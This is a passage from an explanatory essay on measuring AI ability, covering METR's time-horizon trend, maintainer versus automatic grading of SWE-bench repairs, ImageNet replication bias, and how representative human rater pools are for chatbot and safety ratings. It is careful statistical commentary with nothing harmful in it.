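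GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date and estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty, but the curve treats them as equally hard. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depends heavily on which two-hour tasks METR happens to have, and running the same tasks more often wouldn't reduce that dependence.

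### Other software tasks

Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 software repairs from SWE-bench. For models from 2024, horizons on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days. On SWE-bench Verified they doubled about every 70 days. These are some of the horizons behind the two rates:

| | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
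| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

o1's horizon is six times that of Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks and about 60 times on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference may come from how long people were supposed to need. SWE-bench Verified comes with annotators' guesses in four bands, and Kwa and colleagues assigned 3.9 minutes to every task in the band "under 15 minutes". When contractors tried four of these tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took about as long as the annotators had guessed.

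If the easiest tasks take longer than their labels indicate, the weaker models' measured horizons are too short and later progress looks too fast. Multiplying Claude 3 Opus's horizon by the same factor of about 8.4 would raise it from 0.8 to 7 minutes, close to its result on METR's tasks. This correction is crude and rests on four trials, but it makes the 70-day figure poor evidence that models improve faster on SWE-bench. Even perfect agreement would have given METR's trend limited support, because SWE-bench Verified includes only well-specified tasks that a computer can check, and METR's tasks are also of this kind.

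In a second check, Kwa and colleagues compared messier and tidier tasks within METR's suite. They listed 16 ways in which real tasks tend to be messier than benchmark tasks, such as a changing environment, a resource that can run out, or no means of checking an answer. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each feature it had. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. But progress was similar on messier and tidier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups.

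But even the messier group wasn't very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while the team thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR could also grade every task automatically, so the comparison can't show whether models improve as quickly at work that only a person can judge.

Messiness may not affect people and models in the same way. METR took a task, finding a fact in a folder of documents, and made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and the searcher less guidance. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, which wasn't the report's name. With only about a hundred runs, the rise could be luck, but nothing suggests that the added messiness hurt o1 as it hurt people.

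The third check used real work, five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories. One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks. Repository maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's code. METR has both contractor and maintainer times for only four tasks, and on those the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one of the four, the contractor's fix still needed changes before it could be merged.

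Models did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

The horizon therefore also depends on the people whose times are used, and they are themselves a convenience sample. At the ratios in this repository, a one-hour horizon measured with contractors corresponds to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

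### Other kinds of work

These three checks concern software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published results from existing benchmarks to extend the method to other fields. Many of these benchmarks report only one overall score per model, so METR assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score.

Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons from 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. Visual computer use, in which a model operates software by looking at the screen and clicking, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. These were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled more slowly, about every 20 months.

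The evidence for the short horizons is limited. Only one of the benchmarks, OSWorld, gives models images of the screen, and METR had to take its task times from recorded demonstrations. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that OSWorld's designers examined, so the short horizons may reflect one weak skill that many screen tasks require.

A time horizon doesn't make sense for some kinds of task. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. A job's price should roughly indicate how long it takes, and METR doesn't know why it didn't predict success. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks include little of the key skills needed for either.

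### Whether trends are firmer than levels

These differences are too large for any single horizon to describe a model's ability at work in general. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate. Models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks (the average correlation between two models' results is 0.73), so a suite with unusually easy tasks lengthens all the models' horizons together.

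The fitted curve makes the argument exact. Suppose that tasks in the suite are easier for a model than other work of the same length, so that its log-odds of success are higher by $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ inside $\sigma$ has the same effect as lengthening the horizon:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{suite}}=\log_2 h_{\text{target}}+\frac{\delta}{\beta}.$$

If the odds of success are twice as high ($\delta=0.69$) and $\beta$ is 0.6, every horizon is 2.2 times too long. On a logarithmic plot, each model's point moves up by the same distance, so the slope of the line doesn't change.

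An error in the level also changes a forecast less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculated that models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and using an earlier estimate of the doubling time (218 days). Halving the starting horizon would delay this by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

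All this assumes that $\delta$ is the same for old and new models. That assumption fails if models improve faster on the kinds of task that get into benchmarks than on other work, because $\delta$ then grows from one generation to the next. Each time $\delta$ grows by $\beta$, it adds a doubling that wouldn't appear on the target tasks.

There are good reasons to suspect such a drift. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR says that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and concedes that this could cause selection bias. Choosing tasks that current models fail but that seem within reach makes those models look weak and their successors look strong, and both effects steepen the trend. METR also points out that developers can train models on any automatically gradable task, and that they train extensively on such tasks. The July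 2025 comparison raises a similar worry that people may build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect rapid progress.

This objection doesn't apply to some of METR's tasks. METR wrote the few-second tasks without seeing how any model did on them, and dropped only those that more than one person failed. HCAST's designers mostly aimed for realistic tasks rather than the hardest possible ones.

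An error of this kind also matters less for the six-year trend than for a claim that progress has recently sped up. o3's horizon was about 3,300 times GPT-2's, which is nearly 12 doublings. If a factor of ten came from models getting better at benchmark-like tasks in particular, a 330-fold increase would remain, and the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months to between nine and ten. Over a single year with a doubling every four months, the horizon grows eightfold. If even a factor of two came from the same source, the true doubling time would be six months instead of four.

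Recent measurements also rest on the weakest data. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR has since moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, but when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails, and the suite has few that are hard enough.

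### The same tasks with a different grader

A model's score can also be misleading because of how the evaluator defines success. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair succeeds if it passes automatic tests, but a real project accepts it only if a maintainer agrees to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how far these standards differ. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve repositories reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

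The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged, and accepted 68%. METR took this as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' figures were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

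The adjustment assumes that maintainers' inconsistency leads them to reject the same proportion of good AI repairs as of human ones. That may not hold exactly, because a maintainer might recognise a human repair that the project merged years before and be more likely to approve it.

METR counted every repair that failed the automatic tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such repairs, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work. The tests' errors therefore almost all favoured the models. Some of the repairs that maintainers rejected didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer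 would usually revise the code after a review.

Both graders scored the same tasks, so the gap comes from the scoring, and a more representative set of tasks wouldn't remove it. Likewise, grading by maintainers' approval wouldn't correct for the kinds of work that SWE-bench leaves out. A score can have both problems, and correcting one may leave most of the error.

METR also compared the trends under the two standards. The maintainers' figures rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic grader's, as one would expect if models were improving fastest at passing tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three repositories the gap narrowed over time. This is weak evidence that the trend depends on the grader, although there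 is strong evidence that the level does.

The reviewers are a convenience sample too. METR recruited them by unsolicited email and offered a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which may have encouraged them to look harder for faults than usual. The published margins of error come from resampling repairs, so they don't reflect that four other maintainers might have been stricter or more lenient.

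METR compared its 95 issues with the full 500 and found that each model passed the automatic tests at a similar rate on both. This suggests that the two sets are similarly difficult. But the comparison used the automatic grader's results, so it can't show whether maintainers of the other nine repositories have the same standards.

### When matching creates the difference

Researchers who repeat a measurement often try to make the new tasks comparable with the old ones, and this can itself create a difference. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

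*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this drop to the matching. The original ImageNet's builders had collected photographs from the web and asked crowdworkers to select those that fitted a label, such as "throne". The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency. Photographs with a high selection frequency are usually clear examples of the label, and models classify them more accurately.

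Recht and colleagues wanted the new photographs to be as clear as the old ones. They collected candidates from Flickr, showed each to about ten workers, and drew a set whose selection frequencies had the same distribution as ImageNet's.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clearly a photograph shows its label. Most Flickr candidates were poor examples of their labels, so if seven or eight workers out of ten selected one, that result probably overstated its clarity. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a similar filter, so the same result for one of them more likely understated its clarity. An ImageNet photograph is therefore probably clearer than a Flickr candidate that the same share of workers selected.

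Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips.

In a simplified model of the process, they assume that true selection frequencies follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution among the candidates and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution in ImageNet (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the slope of METR's curve). After matching with $n$ workers per photograph, the new set's true frequencies are a mixture of the two. The share that follows ImageNet's distribution is

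$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

and the rest follows the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set is no clearer than the pool it came from. The share shrinks as $n$ grows, but it reaches zero only with infinitely many workers.

To test the explanation on the real photographs, Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh judgements from 40 workers for each image. The average selection frequency had originally been 71% for the old set and 73% for the new one, but in the fresh judgements it was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. They also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

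Correcting for the difference in true selection frequency reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The remainder could come from other changes in the photographs or from years of tuning models to the old test set. The correction relies on a statistical model of frequencies that nobody observes directly, but a second method with different assumptions also reduced the drop, to 4.6 points.

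Gains on the two sets were similar with or without the correction. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.13 points on the new one before the correction and 1.01 after it. On ImageNet, therefore, gains in accuracy carried over to new photographs better than the absolute scores did, although the new photographs came from much the same kind of source as the old ones.

The same error can occur when an evaluator matches work tasks on a rough estimate of difficulty. Suppose an evaluator wants new tasks as short as those in an old benchmark, and looks for them among a company's jobs, most of which take days. Many of the jobs that an annotator marks as "under 15 minutes" will be longer ones that the annotator misjudged. A model will then do worse on the new tasks, and the old benchmark will seem to have overestimated the model's ability. The evaluator can check for this by having a second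 annotator, who hasn't seen the first estimates, judge the selected jobs again.

### Predicting results from what tasks demand

Each new measurement costs money and takes people's time, so some researchers try to predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates every test question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the scales describe a kind of reasoning or knowledge the question demands. For example, a puzzle about someone's false belief might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two other scales describe how unusual a question is and how much work it bundles together, and a separate rating describes how hard the answer is to guess.

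A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a simple classifier for each model to predict from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. This method uses 19 properties of a task to predict success, whereas METR uses only its length.

They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every question. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates among questions with similar predictions.

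| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A large language model trained directly on the question text did just as well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings apparently capture something about difficulty that carries over between tasks, whereas the language model relied more on features specific to its training questions.

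Calibration error matters more than AUROC for estimating an average pass rate, and an error of four points on an unfamiliar benchmark would be a good result. But the four-point figure is an average over many benchmarks, so the error on any one may be larger, particularly if overestimates on some offset underestimates on others.

Predictions on new benchmarks lost the most accuracy for models trained to reason step by step, with AUROC dropping by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of very hard questions and to the many combinations of demands that appear in none of the 20 benchmarks. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy, but haven't tested this. The benchmarks also include few tasks that require a system to act over many steps and respond to changes.

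Every question in the study, including those left out of training, came from a benchmark. To predict how a model would do on real work, an evaluator would rate a sample of real tasks and average the predictions, which amounts to weighting the benchmark on 19 traits instead of one. Selection on traits the ratings don't measure would still be a problem. The METR issue that required comments in ten files would probably get low ratings for reasoning and knowledge, so the classifier might well predict success on a task that every model failed.

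## Comparing rater pools with the populations they stand for

The maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench repairs for METR judged work that automatic tests could also grade. For many other questions, such as whether an image is offensive or which of two chatbots gives better advice, people's ratings are the only measure available. In those cases, the score is an average over raters as well as tasks. The target population for the raters might be a country's adults, a product's customers or everyone who could come across the image.

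### How people become raters

Many raters come from crowdwork platforms such as Prolific, whose members choose which paid studies to join. Vendors supply others, and public voting sites take whoever visits. Some projects mix sources. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety benchmark for six Asian countries. Its raters came from vendors in Singapore and India, and from volunteer research teams in South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. A difference between Singapore and Taiwan in such data could reflect culture or the difference between paid workers and volunteer researchers.

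Some raters aren't meant to represent the public. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who give their own view, from trained raters, who apply detailed guidelines. Representativeness matters when the claim is about what people think. A company checking whether its model follows the company's rules needs raters who understand those rules, and a random sample of the public would do that job badly.

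An image-safety study by Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, shows how much selection can happen before anyone rates anything. They recruited Prolific members to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The resulting dataset, DIVE, has 637 raters in its main analysis, spread almost evenly over 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. To take part, a person had to meet all of these conditions:

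| Condition | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Membership of Prolific | Most of the public |
| Prior consent to studies with harmful content | People who avoid such material |
| At least a technical or community college education | People who stopped earlier |
| An approval rate of 95 or above | Members whose past work researchers rejected more often |
| Fluent English, and residence in the US or UK | Most of the world |

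Raters must consent before seeing violent images, but people who find such images most upsetting have the most reason to decline. DIVE's raters therefore probably find the images less harmful than the public would. The approval rule also has a sensible purpose, but it might remove some people whose honest answers looked odd to earlier researchers.

Recruiting equal numbers from each ethnic group covers all the groups well but doesn't match the population of either country. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for "how harmful to you" was 0.77 among White raters and 1.20 among Black raters, with the three other ethnic groups in between. Giving the five groups equal weight produces an average of 0.96. In a population that was 70% White, with the other four groups equal in size, the average would be 0.84. An analyst can make that correction, but can't adjust for people who never agreed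 to view the material, because they gave no ratings.

DIVE's demographic groups may also count different people than census categories with the same names. Its "South Asian" group includes Southeast Asian members of Prolific, its "East Asian" group includes Middle Eastern members, and its "Gen X" group includes everyone aged 44 or over.

### A ranking adjusted to the census

HUMAINE is the largest attempt to rank chatbots with a demographically planned pool. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that recruited pools are better than volunteer pools.

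Participants chose a topic and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two anonymous models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities, such as communication style. Recruitment covered 22 strata across the US and UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a young Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them.

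The statistical model gives each chatbot $i$ a general skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_{i,g}$ for each group $g$. When a rater compares chatbots $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_{g}(u_{i,g}-u_{j,g}),$$

where the sum runs over the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. The chances that $i$ wins, ties or loses are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With an advantage of 0.2 and $\nu=0.22$, chatbot $i$ wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%.

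For the overall ranking, Petrova and colleagues replace the individual rater's groups with the census mix:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}}=\theta_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\sum_g w_g\,u_{i,g}.$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of the population in group $g$, and the weights add up to one separately for age, ethnicity and politics. This is post-stratification applied to preferences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

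Age divided the raters most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this movement must be noise. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons spread over 378 possible pairs of models, so each pair was compared only about five to seven times on average. The statistical model compensates by pulling each group's results towards the overall average, but when two models are nearly tied, a tiny change can still swap their ranks. Noise should also affect the ethnic and political rankings, though, so the larger figure for age is decent evidence of a real difference.

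Petrova and colleagues don't report the overall ranking without the census adjustment, so their results don't show how far the adjustment moves it. I expect the effect of age to be modest, because adults in both countries divide fairly evenly among the three age bands, much as the recruited strata do. The ethnic weights are far from equal, but ethnic groups disagreed less about the models.

The adjustment would matter more for a pool with a lopsided age mix. Suppose 58% of people under 35 prefer model X to model Y, compared with 50% of those aged 35 to 54 and 42% of those aged 55 or over. If the three groups are equal in size in the population, the models tie. On a voting site where 80% of voters are under 35 and 5% are 55 or over, X wins 56% of the votes.

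Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, may have this problem, but outsiders can't check. Petrova and colleagues describe its users as anonymous and self-selected. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only group label in its public data is the language of the prompt, so nobody can weight those votes by age or education. This is a serious weakness for claims about the general public, but the site's visitors could represent people who like to try new chatbots better than a census-weighted sample would.

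### What HUMAINE's design cannot reach

The census weights use each trait's shares separately, and the model adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together. As with raking, this can produce errors if a combination of traits has an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Petrova and colleagues looked for such interactions in how often people declared a tie. Interactions between age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups in the US, but those between politics and ethnicity accounted for 50% in the UK.

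The 50% is less serious than it sounds, because it is a share of fairly small differences and some of the British cells are tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK contributed 26 observations, so a tie rate near 10% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The largest interaction in the US was only two points. But tie rates measure how decisive people are, and two groups could declare ties equally often while preferring different models.

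HUMAINE didn't stratify by gender, education or income. It also let participants choose their topics, which makes the conversations more natural but makes the age difference hard to explain. Older people may like different answers to the same question, or they may ask different questions. Information seeking made up 71.5% of the conversations and technical assistance 2.4%, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well models help with programming.

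Weighting the answers of British and American raters cannot supply the views of people elsewhere. In one test from Parrish and colleagues, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. A rater in Ohio would probably see no problem. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral", so the present could offend. Their benchmark has native raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, because the advice to give the clock is physically harmless.

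### Copying the ratings of a missing group

Developers also use human ratings to train classifiers that label far more content than people could, and an unbalanced rater pool can affect those labels too. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simple correction, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, which copies ratings from underrepresented groups until each group's share of the training data matches its share of the population.

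Suppose the population has equal numbers of type A people, who seldom find tweets offensive, and type B people, who often do. Each tweet has six ratings from A and three from B.

1. Divide each type's population share by its share of the pool. The weights are $0.5\div0.667=0.75$ for A and $0.5\div0.333=1.5$ for B.
2. Multiply both by a convenient constant, here $4/3$, which gives 1 and 2.
3. Round each weight to a whole number and keep that many copies of each rating. Every B rating now appears twice, so the tweet has six ratings of each type.

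Rounding the weights can undo the correction. Weights of 1 and 1.4 both round to 1, but multiplying them by five first gives 5 and 7, which keeps their ratio. Copying also adds no new opinions. By a standard survey formula, the 12 ratings in the example are about as precise as eight independent, equally weighted ones.

To test the method, Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 real tweets and took 12 ratings of each. They simulated the two types of rater. If a share $p$ of the real raters called a tweet offensive, a type A rater did so with probability $p-\beta$ and a type B rater with probability $p+\beta$, cut off at 0 and 1. The bias $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, on a balanced pool, two unbalanced pools and a pool corrected by copying.

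With $p=50\%$ and $\beta=20$ points, type A raters call the tweet offensive 30% of the time and type B raters 70%. The average is 43% with six A and three B ratings, 40% with nine and three, and 50% after copying. Classifiers trained on unbalanced pools likewise gave probabilities further from the real raters' proportions, and the error grew with $\beta$. The classifier trained on copied ratings did about as well as the one trained on the balanced pool.

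Accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly differed between the pools. A shift from 80% to 73% offensive doesn't change a tweet's label, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would miss the shift.

For hate speech, copying brought no clear improvement. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data and to their simulation's design, and the formulas suggest how the design contributed. If none of the 12 real raters called a tweet hate speech and $\beta=20$ points, type A raters call it hate speech 0% of the time, because their rate can't go below zero, and type B raters do so 20% of the time. A balanced pool therefore averages 10% and the unbalanced pool 6.7%. The unbalanced pool looks better because both are compared with the real raters' 0%.

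The hate speech results were more encouraging for difficult tweets, those that 40% to 60% of the real raters had flagged. The cut-off has no effect on these tweets, and the balanced and corrected pools did better than the unbalanced ones. But the experiment assumed that the evaluator knows each rater's type and that type shifts every rating by a known amount. Age and ethnicity predict real people's ratings much less reliably, so correcting for them would usually remove less of the error.

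### When rater traits matter

Raters' demographic traits made little difference in one large study. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 550 raters judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to a frightened team. The dilemmas tested empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For each one, ten raters chose which action was better.

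The share of choices that favoured each trait was similar across groups. For empathy, it was 42% among both American and English raters, 41% among women and 43% among men. Age groups also differed most on empathy, with a share of 47% among people under 35 and 41% among those aged 45 to 54. Taubenfeld and colleagues call the rates consistent, which is fair for most of the comparisons.

But these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, and differences on individual dilemmas can cancel out. If younger raters are 20 points more likely to choose the empathetic action in half the dilemmas and 20 points less likely in the other half, the average gap is zero. DIVE's three age groups gave almost identical average ratings of personal harm (0.96, 0.96 and 0.97), yet in simulated safety reviews the youngest group flagged more biased images than the older groups.

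Even where DIVE's groups differ on average, individuals within them differ much more. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man (50% would mean no difference). Rastogi and colleagues also simulated reviews in which two separate panels judged each image, one with five raters from a single group and the other with five from the rest of the pool. The South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other panel passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. That share is small for an average score but important to anyone looking for missed harms.

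The choice of images also made disagreement more likely. Rastogi and colleagues took them from a larger collection and gave priority to images on which earlier reviewers had disagreed. In 53% of the final set, two to four of six reviewers had called the image unsafe, compared with about 17% of the original collection. Groups can't differ much when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of raters give the same answer, two equally large groups can differ by at most ten percentage points, whereas on an evenly divided question they could be completely opposed.

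The wording of the question also matters. When DIVE's raters judged how harmful *others* would find an image, the figure for Black and White raters fell from 57% to 53%, and the figure for women and men fell from 55% to 52%. People seem to agree more about what might offend others than about what offends themselves. A study that asks raters to predict other people's reactions may therefore need a less carefully balanced pool than one that asks for their own.

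No single trait explains all these results. Age mattered most in HUMAINE and least in DIVE, where ethnicity mattered most. That may be because many of DIVE's images concern ethnic stereotypes, while HUMAINE's raters were choosing a conversational partner. The study of dilemmas doesn't report results by ethnicity or politics, so it doesn't show whether those traits matter for advice. Combinations of traits can matter too. In DIVE, Black raters under 44 agreed with each other noticeably more than with everyone else, but the difference was only slight among older Black raters.

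Differences in average scores can also come from how people use a rating scale. Mishra and colleagues separate how severe a rater thinks a violation is from the number the rater gives it. Two people may be equally disturbed by an image but score it differently because one reserves the top score for the most extreme cases. Mishra and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's higher scores go with more severe violations, using either trained raters or the rest of the crowd as the reference. If an evaluator kept only the raters who did well when compared with trained raters, the pool would shift towards people who already agree with the policy.

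### Why matching demographics may not be enough

Suppose 60% of Prolific members aged 55 or over prefer a model's long answers, but only 45% of other people that age do. Weighting to the census corrects the age group's share but still applies the 60% figure to everyone in it. There is reason to expect this kind of unmeasured selection, because a 70-year-old who does paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age and may have used many more chatbots.

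In Pew's tests on online volunteer panels, demographic weighting removed only about a tenth of the average error, though the share may differ for ratings of AI. To measure the error in those ratings directly, an evaluator would have to give the same comparisons to platform members and to a probability sample of non-members, then compare people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. HUMAINE has no such comparison group.

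Some ratings may also not come from the person who signed up. Bots can fill in forms, and real participants can paste the questions into a chatbot. HUMAINE used a small language model to detect one-word messages, repetition and attempts to game the system, and removed people after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. DIVE included five plainly harmless images, such as a photograph of a dog, and reviewed suspicious patterns by hand. Its main analysis uses 31,980 of 35,164 ratings, which suggests that the checks removed about 9%.

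These checks are good at finding careless people. They are much weaker against an AI system that writes fluent messages and can recognise a harmless dog, so neither removal rate estimates how many ratings came from AI. HUMAINE's rule may also have made the conversations less typical, since many real users send very short messages.

The study of dilemmas shows how AI-written ratings could change the results. When people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group prefer an option. If a tenth of each group uses a chatbot that picks that option 91% of the time, the measured shares become 63% and 45%. Measured overall support rises from 50% to 54%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 18.

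If 30% of each group did this, overall support would reach 62% and the gap would shrink to 14 points. Demographic weights couldn't fix this, because the participants' ages and ethnicities would be correct. The ratings would reflect less of what those participants think, so the evaluator might conclude that demographic traits matter less than they do.

Telling a chatbot to answer as a member of some group may not help much. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small Gemma model, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of only about 0.23 with those of the people it was imitating. A larger model might do better.

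### Choosing models when the mix of raters is unknown

Sometimes an evaluator has votes from several groups but doesn't know how large each group will be among future users. Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing models that do tolerably well under every plausible mix of groups. Their method starts from a *maximal lottery*, which picks one model at random, with probabilities set so that the pick wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival.

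Their example has three models and two groups of users. I have turned their margins into win rates:

| Match | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | Model 1 wins 80% | Model 1 wins 80% |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | Model 2 wins 80% | Model 2 wins 80% |
| Model 1 against Model 3 | Model 1 wins 80% | Model 3 wins 80% |

English speakers clearly prefer Model 1. Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1, so no ranking can describe their preferences.

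If 51% of users speak English, Model 1 narrowly beats Model 3 overall, and the maximal lottery always picks Model 1. If only 49% do, Model 3 narrowly beats Model 1, and the lottery picks each of them about half the time, with a 1% chance of picking Model 2. A two-point error in the share of English speakers can therefore change the recommendation substantially.

A *robust lottery* maximises the worst win rate over all the mixes that the evaluator considers possible. If any mix is possible, the robust lottery here picks Model 1 with probability two-thirds and Model 2 with probability one-third. Against Model 3 among Spanish speakers, it wins $\tfrac23\times20\%+\tfrac13\times80\%=40\%$ of the time. Against Model 1 among English speakers, it wins $\tfrac23\times50\%+\tfrac13\times20\%=40\%$. No rival holds it below 40% in either group, so it guarantees a 40% win rate, compared with 20% for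 Model 1 alone.

The robust lottery includes Model 2, even though it loses to Model 1 in both languages, because it protects against Model 3. If the evaluator knows that between 55% and 65% of users speak English, this protection is unnecessary. Model 1 beats both other models under every mix in that range, so the lottery selects only Model 1.

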